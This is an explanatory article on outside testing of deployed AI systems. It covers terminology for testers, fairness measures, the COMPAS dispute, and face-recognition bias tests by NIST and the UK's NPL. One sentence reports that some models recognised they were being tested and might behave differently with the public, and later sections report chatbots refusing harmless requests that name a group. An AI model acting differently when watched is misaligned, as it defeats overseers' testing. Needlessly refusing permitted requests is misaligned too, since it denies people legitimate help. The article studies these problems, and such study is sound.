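# Third-party testing of deployed AI systems: incentives, access, and errors that affect particular groups

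## What third-party testing of a deployed AI system is

Third-party testing of a deployed AI system means that people outside a company examine an AI product that is already in use. The product may be a general-purpose chatbot, or it may rank job applicants, score borrowers, match faces for a police force or select welfare claims for a fraud check. Testers look for security holes and dangerous advice, and they often check whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. An overall accuracy figure does not show these differences. A program that is right nine times in ten overall can still be wrong about a third of the older applicants.

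Such inspections are routine in finance, health care and food safety but fairly new in AI. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and found journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies doing similar work. The people doing this work do not share a vocabulary, which causes much of the confusion about who has tested what.

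### The system and the companies behind it

A model is the trained part of an AI product that turns an input into an output. Few people use a model on its own. A bank's chatbot might consist of a model licensed from another company, hidden instructions from the bank about what to discuss, a filter that blocks certain replies, and a web page that cuts off long questions. The deployed system is all of this together, as it is used by real people or to make decisions about them. If the chatbot works badly for customers with poor English, the fault may be in the model or in the filter, and a test of the model alone would miss a fault in the filter.

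Larger AI systems can link several models in a chain that starts with data collection and ends with a person's decision (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies with the most advanced AI, uses the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole system. The same model can also perform differently from one hosting company to another. Hosts vary in how much text they let a model take in at once, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It advises testers to compare their first scores with published ones and investigate any large gap.

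The developer of an AI system builds it, and the deployer, such as an employer or a police force, uses it on people. Sometimes one organisation does both. *Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on developers, because they control the AI's basic behaviour and because fixing a problem at the source improves every product built on it. That focus makes sense for the dangers the proposal addresses. It is less help to a rejected job applicant, since the employer may have chosen the cut-off score, and a clean report on the developer does not cover a cut-off the developer never saw. The proposal accepts that somebody also has to assess particular uses in high-risk settings.

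### First, second and third parties

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their relationship to the company whose system they test. First parties are the company's own staff, second parties are researchers who work for it under contract, and third parties have no contractual relationship with it. These categories form a spectrum, with grey areas throughout. The essay summarises *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors.

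The contract matters because it can give the company control over the testing. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, Bogen (2025) judges independence by who decides which systems the tester examines, which questions the tester may ask, and whether the findings are made public. A hired tester can be scrupulous and still be limited to the questions the company wanted answered.

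Other writers define the categories differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an outsider hired by the company an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for people the company has not hired, including regulators and journalists. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinction and also counts users and affected communities as third parties. But in the conventional usage that *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes, a third party is an ostensibly independent firm "engaged specifically to conduct the audit", and the work of journalists and academics is not usually called an audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts another team in the same company as a second party and an independent certifier as a third. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract "internal". The same consultancy doing the same job can therefore be an external, second-party,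 third-party or internal auditor, depending on the paper.

Laws tend to use the loose sense. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly audits by "independent auditors", whom Birhane and colleagues classify as internal. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent third-party audits of the developers of the most advanced AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must "retain a third party" every year from 2028, so the developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work. Elsewhere in the act, "third party" means an outsider to whom a developer makes its model available. Industry usage is also loose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies,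 uses "third-party assessments" for checks that its members arrange.

The strict sense is the better one to think with. It keeps in view who hired the tester, which the loose sense hides.

### Kinds of outside testing

Bogen complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. They are worth keeping apart:

- An evaluation is any measurement of what a system does, with or without a pass mark.
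- Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad outputs or find weak points.
- An audit holds a system, or the company behind it, to a stated criterion and reaches a finding.
- Assurance is the confidence that other people can reasonably place in such a finding, given how much the auditors checked for themselves.

A tester who finds that a hiring screen rejects a quarter of qualified applicants has done an evaluation. It becomes an audit if someone has set a limit, such as a tenth, and the tester reports that the screen exceeds it.

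A company can invite outsiders to do any of this. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a Stanford workshop talk in which a speaker from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, listed three forms of outside work. OpenAI recruits a network of red teamers to find new risks, arranges assessments by specialists, including government institutes, and funds independent research. All three were called third-party evaluation, though OpenAI had solicited, arranged or paid for the work. Outsiders also test without an invitation. Academics probe products from the outside, and ordinary users find faults by chance and sometimes send in a flaw report. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deborah Raji reserves "third-party audit" for uninvited work of this kind, often done on behalf of the group that the system affects.

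### Why test again after release

Most testing happens before release, in controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". It gives several reasons why earlier test results are no longer a reliable guide at that point. Real users type things that no tester thought of. The same input can produce different outputs, so a system may pass a laboratory test by luck. Some models have also recognised that they were being tested, so they may behave differently with the public.

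Uses vary as well. Teachers who plan lessons with a chatbot and programmers who write code with it are in effect using different products, as Vadlamani and colleagues observe, and an average over both doesn't accurately describe either. The people a system is used on change too. A screening tool that an employer tried out on last year's applicants may be used on a quite different group this year.

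A company can replace a deployed system's model, rewrite its hidden instructions or tighten a filter overnight, and outside testers may not be told. A finding from March may then describe a product that no longer exists in June. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit conclusion carry an expiry date, and that certificates lapse, or at least go back for review, when the system changes materially. Testers without inside access to the company have a cruder option, which is to record the date and system version and run the test again.

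Problems are also harder to fix after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that when the British and American government institutes tested models before launch, they found safety problems that the developers fixed before anybody used the product. Once a system is deployed, people keep relying on it while engineers fix it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that there isn't time to retrain the model from scratch, so the company has to patch it. The patch doesn't help people the system has already harmed, such as applicants it wrongly rejected.

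### Four ways of being right or wrong

Any system that sorts people into yes and no can make two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error. In a made-up example, 100 people apply for a job, 40 of them could do it, and an AI screen decides who gets an interview.

| | Could do the job | Could not do the job | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen passes | 30 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 42 |
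| Screen rejects | 10 (false negatives) | 48 (true negatives) | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the screen rejected (10 of 40, or 25%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it let through (12 of 60, or 20%). The selection rate is the share of everyone screened who got an interview (42 of 100, or 42%).

Adjusting the bar to reduce one error increases the other. An employer worried about missing a strong candidate can lower the bar, which lets through some of the ten but also more unsuitable applicants. An employer short of interview time will raise it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses this choice to show that a tester must know what a system is for before choosing a measure. The employer's purpose is not the only consideration, because a false positive wastes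 an hour of the employer's time, while a false negative means an applicant loses the job.

A "positive" result means that the system detected what it was designed to detect, not that the result is good news. In a welfare fraud check, a positive is a claimant flagged for suspected fraud, and a false positive is an honest claimant under investigation.

Much of the difficulty of outside testing comes from missing information. The employer in the example would never see the full table. It meets the 42 people who passed and can eventually find out which 12 were mistakes, but the ten good candidates who didn't pass have gone elsewhere, and nobody counts them. The table also doesn't show who those ten are. They might be a fair cross-section of the applicants, or eight of them might be over fifty.

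### Three testers

These definitions can be hard to apply to real testers. Suppose a journalist opens an ordinary account with a chatbot and spends a month asking it questions. The journalist has a contract with the company, because opening an account means accepting the terms of service. Longpre and Appel point out that such terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can deter people from looking for flaws. So "no contract" has to mean no contract for the testing. On that reading, the journalist is a third party, because the company chose neither the tester nor the questions. If the article names the product and holds it to a stated expectation, it is also an audit by the definition of Birhane and colleagues, even if the newspaper doesn't call it one. The journalist tests the real deployed system, including its filters, but only through its inputs and outputs.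 An employer's hiring screen can't be tested this way, because it has no public account to open.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor is strictly a second party, although the act has safeguards that many hired testers lack. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, unredacted, but the developer may impose confidentiality, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The public receives a summary and a redacted report. The auditor sees far more than the journalist does, but the audit only covers whether the developer complies with the act's rules on catastrophic risk, which means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. Even a thorough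 audit might not show whether the company's chatbot gives worse answers to some groups than to others.

A government institute that tests AI systems by agreement with the company falls in a grey area between second and third party. The company has not hired it, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts regulatory agencies as third parties. But the institute needs the company's consent, while a regulator with legal powers can insist on testing. Stating the terms of the agreement is more informative than arguing over the label. Much of this testing also takes place before the system is deployed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives priority to misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, to AI that acts on its own, and to effects on individuals and society such as manipulation and unsafe advice. These are mostly dangers to people in general, and looking for errors that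 affect particular groups is a separate task.

Using a tester from outside the company does little by itself to show whether a deployed system fails some people more than others. Someone still has to work out which errors to look for, what it takes to find them, and why anyone would look for them or allow the testing.

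## What counts as a group-specific error

A group-specific error is one that a system makes more often for one group of people than for another, or that has worse effects on one group. To measure this, a tester has to choose which mistakes to count and what to divide them by. Two testers who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, as happened publicly in 2016 with a risk score that American courts use.

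### The measures

Suppose that in the earlier hiring example 60 of the 100 applicants were under 50 and 40 were 50 or older, and that 40% of each group could do the job. Of the ten suitable people the AI screen rejected, eight were in the older group. The table below splits the results by age and adds precision, the share of the people picked out by a system who were picked correctly. Statisticians also call this the positive predictive value (PPV).

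| Measure | Calculation | Under 50 | 50 or over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | passed ÷ everyone screened | 30/60 = 50% | 12/40 = 30% |
| False negative rate | suitable but rejected ÷ all suitable | 2/24 = 8% | 8/16 = 50% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable but passed ÷ all unsuitable | 8/36 = 22% | 4/24 = 17% |
| Precision | suitable and passed ÷ all passed | 22/30 = 73% | 8/12 = 67% |

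The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two selection rates, here 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, here 0.6. The two measures can give different impressions. Selection rates of 5% and 3% also have a ratio of 0.6, but the gap is only two percentage points. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the rule to employment discrimination law.

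Testers usually compare the other three measures by subtracting one group's figure from the other's. The differences here are 42 percentage points for the false negative rate, 6 for the false positive rate and 7 for precision. The older applicants were as suitable as the younger ones, but the screen rejected half of the suitable older applicants. A tester who reported only precision and false positives would have missed most of the problem.

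### Parity gaps measure difference, not error

Selection rates are easy to get because the tester only needs to know each person's group and whether they passed. Error rates also require the correct answers, which an employer seldom has for the people it rejected. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on parity in selection rates. Audit research relies on it too. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents its method for parity alone, for simplicity. The auditor sets a tolerance, and a company fails if the gap between groups exceeds it.

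But a parity gap does not in itself measure error, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A screen that made no errors would still show a gap if a larger share of one group could do the job. An employer can also close the gap without correcting any mistakes. If the screen in the example let through eight more older applicants, all of them unsuitable, both groups would have a selection rate of 50%, but the eight good older candidates would still be rejected. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) warns about such perverse fixes. A parity gap on its own is best treated as a difference that needs explaining.

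### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica requested public records to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched those scores to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as higher risk and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

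| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher-risk, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the right comparison was precision, the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who reoffended. Northpointe argued that this share was about the same across races, so the label meant the same thing for everyone.

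Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a large imbalance in error rates even at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the one ProPublica used and some critics thought too low. ProPublica's dataset did contain a mistake, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake distorts precision but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its case.

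The scores also appear to meet Northpointe's chosen standard less well when the groups are men and women. In ProPublica's data, 61% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Northpointe had a separate version of its tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

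### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the dispute had no technical solution. Take 1,000 people from one group, and let *p* be the share who will reoffend, known as the base rate. The score correctly flags every reoffender it does not miss, which makes 1,000 × *p* × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. At a precision of 0.6, for example, there are two false flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the false flags by the number of people who will not reoffend, 1,000 × (1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate:

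FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, the score correctly flags 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags about 233 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 20%. Precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates.

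In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Under the formula, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a parallel result for calibrated scores, meaning that in each group, 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 reoffend. The scores in a group then add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, where *p* is the group's base rate, *y* is the average score of its reoffenders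 and *x* is the average score of its other members. Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

Parity conflicts with equal error rates in a similar way. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay a mortgage. A screen that passes 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups, meets both standards but is no better than choosing applicants at random.

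There are partial ways around the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a separate cut-off for each group can equalise error rates, though precision must then differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats base rates as changeable, because people respond to how a system will treat them. Error rates and precision can then both be equal across groups. But if one group finds it harder to comply, the system has to attach higher stakes to its decisions about that group, which is another kind of unequal treatment.

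Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of measures can certify a system as fair. If two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will show a gap, even if the base rates are equal.

### Whose errors count

A tester has to decide which errors matter most, and to whom. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) connect fairness measures to the people who would care about them. An innocent defendant, for example, would want equal false positive rates, which would give them the same chance of release as innocent people in other groups.

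Corbett-Davies and Goel object that the false positive rate depends heavily on who else is in the group. Suppose police began arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial. The Black false positive rate would fall, because the same number of wrongly detained people would be divided by a larger number of people who would not reoffend, but nobody would be better off. This is a good reason not to treat a gap between groups as proof of a faulty score, though the 805 Black defendants who were labelled higher risk and did not reoffend still bore the burden of that label.

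A false negative harms different people in different systems. In hiring and lending, a suitable applicant loses the job or the loan. With COMPAS, the defendant benefits and the public bears the risk. Lenders and employers have no outcomes for the people they turned away, and the outcomes that are recorded can also be wrong. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, arrest records partly measure policing, and every measure based on those records has the same flaw.

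Precision suits the decision-maker, who sees only the score and needs it to mean the same for everyone, but it leaves out the people whom the system wrongly passed over. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds that unequal error rates can affect who trains or applies for a job.

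Parity makes most sense when nearly everyone wants the favourable outcome, or when the recorded outcomes are too unreliable to use. It also appeals to people who see the difference in base rates as unjust in itself. Chouldechova finds parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, where it would mean labelling equal shares of each group as high risk regardless of how many in each group reoffend.

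Corbett-Davies and Goel would drop all of these tests and apply one cut-off to the most accurate risk estimates available. That holds everyone to the same standard, but it assumes the estimates are sound and mistakes harm everyone equally. Outsiders who suspect a system of failing some people have little reason to trust its estimates at the start. Error rates are a better starting point, reported with base rates and precision so that readers can see where a gap comes from.

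### Errors in generated text

Chatbot refusals can produce errors much like those of a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and fulfilling a harmful one is a false negative. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that merely naming a group in a harmless prompt can trigger a refusal, which obstructs legitimate discussion of that group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that refusal rates for harmful requests were among the lowest when the target was American, Canadian or French, and among the highest when the target was Mexican. A high refusal rate can therefore protect a group or exclude it, depending on whether the requests are harmful.

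Sometimes there is no agreement on whether the model should answer. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that interpret images, and one of them, Qwen2-VL, refused 51% of the time when the person pictured was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates were all between 0.8% and 1.6%. Qwen2-VL typically explained that judgments should not be based on appearance. A tester who agrees would count the answers, rather than the refusals, as mistakes. Without an agreed right answer, the gap is a disparity, like a difference in hiring rates between groups.

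Answers can also be worse for some users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions with right answers. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models tested were less accurate for users with little education or limited English. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both poorly educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The models are long out of date and some of the biographies were close to caricature, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. Testers can still use the method to measure quality of service by group.

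Later work suggests caution about the cause. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models harmless classification tasks and told them to adopt various personas. On average, the models refused 15% of the time with a Black persona, 12% with a white persona and 4% with an able-bodied one, so the mention of race may matter more than which race it is. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did, and the persona had less effect in more capable models.

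Stereotyped or demeaning content is harder to count. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found replies that mocked the user's way of speaking. They call this "representation harm" and use "allocation harm" for the unequal supply of reliable information. A stereotype may be visible only across many outputs. If a chatbot writes a hundred stories about surgeons and every surgeon is a man, no single story contains a mistake, so the tester has to judge the whole set.

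### Error, disparity and unlawful discrimination

An error is a wrong result, a disparity is a difference between groups, and neither is automatically illegal. American law separates disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule held back Black employees and had little to do with the work. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the same disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

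*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps that courts generally follow in disparate impact cases under Title VII, the main American law on employment discrimination. First, the worker shows a disparity in outcomes. The employer may answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The worker must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer about as well.

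Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not age, so suppose the two groups in the hiring example were men and women. An impact ratio of 0.6 would help with the first step of the test. The error rates would matter more in the later steps, because a screen that rejects half of the suitable women is a poor way to find suitable staff, and a better one may well exist. A chatbot that gives worse answers to people with little schooling is unlikely to face this test, since Title VII applies only to employment and does not list education.

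## Measuring error rates group by group

A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for each group. The tester chooses the groups, collects test cases with known correct answers, and fixes the threshold, which is the score at which the system's answer changes from no to yes. After running the cases through the system, the tester calculates each group's error rates and how uncertain they are. With many groups, some will differ by chance alone, so the tester has to allow for that.

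### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) set the pattern for such tests. They examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. They grouped faces by skin type rather than race, because skin colour varies widely among people who share a racial label, and the labels differ between countries. They merged a six-point scale from dermatology into a lighter and a darker half, so that mislabelling a face by one point would seldom change its group. Splitting each half by sex gave four groups.

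Existing collections of test photographs contained too few darker-skinned women; one had about 22 among 500 people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist decided the skin-type labels, and the gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. The products returned only "male" or "female", with a confidence score in IBM's case, so the testers could not change the threshold each company had set between the two labels.

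The tests took place in April and May 2017 and gave these error rates:

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

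Face++ misclassified 10% of people overall, but more than a third of darker-skinned women and fewer than one in a hundred men. The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but the figures fit better as the share of each group that a product misclassified. For example, IBM's 34.7% error rate for the 271 darker-skinned women would mean 94 errors, or 61% of all its errors, which matches the share the paper reports.

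The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so photo quality might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, where the portraits were good and skin types varied. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 24% of the darker-skinned women and none of the other South Africans. This doesn't prove skin colour was the cause, since darker skin may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training photos. The results are also old, and a re-test of the same companies the following year found much lower error rates.

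### How many people a test needs

An error rate from a sample is only an estimate. IBM's 34.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 40%, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. With a gap as large as IBM's, the uncertainty hardly matters. Smaller gaps need many more people. To tell a miss rate of *p*₁ in one group from *p*₂ in another, each group needs roughly

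*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices: accepting a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and requiring an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real gap. For miss rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

Those 430 must all be people the system should have picked out, because only they can be wrongly missed. If one applicant in ten is suitable for a job, the tester needs about 4,300 applicants from each group. Telling a miss rate of 10% from one of 30% takes only about 60 suitable applicants per group, but telling 5% from 7.5% takes nearly 1,500. An outside tester with a few hundred cases can therefore detect a large gap but will often miss one where one group's error rate is double the other's.

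A test on a small group can also find no errors even when the system's true error rate is substantial. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For 60 trials, that is about 5%. In *Gender Shades*, none of the three products misclassified any of the 27 lighter-skinned South African women, but their true error rates for that group could still have been above 10%.

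### NIST's face-recognition tests

Face-recognition software, unlike software that guesses a person's sex, scores how similar two faces are. A search compares one photo with every face in a database. A false positive is a match with the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to find someone who is in the database. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images. NIST found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than three.

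NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains the current search test, for which developers submit prototype algorithms. NIST searches for about 858,000 visa-style photos in a database of 728,000 border photos and reports results for eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database give a false match one time in 500. Keeping the same threshold for every group imitates real use, because a system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photo.

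In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women would be around 40% of searches, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times as high, so the choice of supplier matters a great deal.

The 200-fold figure is partly due to the database, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances of a false match. Dividing by the number of women in each group lowers the ratio to about 60. NIST uses a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men to show how small error rates add up. In its example, two different women match by mistake once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then produces a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though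 the database holds fewer women.

False positives occur even with excellent photos. False negatives depend much more on photo quality, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underexposure of dark skin as one cause. A test that uses only good portraits may therefore understate the differences between groups in false negative rates. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) says that leading algorithms will always find a person if the photos are recent enough and good enough, but still lists demographics among the caveats.

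### Police face search in the UK

British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The ministry commissioned the country's national measurement institute to test the search software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025. That arrangement makes the institute, strictly speaking, a second party.

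*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), describes the method. NPL used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, who had stated their own ethnicity. It mixed them into about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from six groups. To measure misses, NPL left a volunteer's reference photo in the database and searched with another picture of the same person. To measure false positives, it took the reference photo out and searched again.

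| Group | False positives, threshold 0.85 | False positives, threshold 0.80 | False positives, threshold 0.70 | Misses, threshold 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |

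At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives in any group but missed 8% of the people it should have found. Lowering the threshold recovered nearly all of them, but the resulting false positives fell mainly on Black and Asian people. NPL does not give the threshold that police use. The Home Office says that a search at the police setting finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In NPL's results, the overall hit rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where false positive rates differ widely between groups.

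Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

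The people at risk are those whose custody photos come up by mistake. NPL estimated who they would be if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. Asian men made up about 7% of those arrests but 27% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Unlike NPL's database, the real one is not evenly balanced, so the true share may differ. The rates also cover only the software. In deployment, trained officers check every candidate, and NPL did not test how many mistakes they catch.

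Sampling error is a further limit. The 9.9% false positive rate for Black women has an interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The interval is wide because the searches used several photos each of only 60 women, and if one photo of a woman produces a false match, her other photos are likely to as well. Testers should therefore base sample sizes on the number of people rather than the number of photos.

NPL also ran twelve main comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each to about 0.4%. NPL considered a correction unnecessary. Its main findings would have remained statistically significant with one, because gaps as large as those between ethnic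 groups, or between Black women and Black men in false positives, would arise by luck less than 0.1% of the time. The overall gap between women and men in false positives would not have remained significant, because a gap that large would arise by luck 2.5% of the time. Correction also requires a larger sample. With twelve comparisons, the number of true positives needed per group rises from 430 to about 760.

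Cognitec said that police were using an old version of its software and that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says NPL found settings at which the new software shows no significant variation between groups.

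A finding of "no significant variation" can mean that error rates are similar across groups or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, NPL rated the software equitable, but only three volunteers set off a false alert, which is too few to compare groups. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, NPL found significant differences in false alerts and rated the same software not equitable. The low number of false alerts at the higher threshold, about one per 5,700 passers-by with that watchlist, is good in itself. But if a system passes whenever a test finds no significant differences, it can pass more easily when the test is small. NPL should also report the largest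 gap between groups that its data cannot rule out.

These findings affect what police do. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after receiving a Cambridge study (Essex Police, 2026). Three months later it received NPL's results, which showed no significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65.

### Combined groups

Testing by race and then by sex can miss errors that affect a particular combination of the two. Suppose a hiring screen rejects every suitable Black woman and every suitable white man, and passes every suitable Black man and every suitable white woman. If the four groups are the same size, the screen wrongly rejects 50% of the suitable applicants of each race and each sex, so neither comparison shows a difference.

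Age can affect error rates as much as sex or origin. NIST reports that one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

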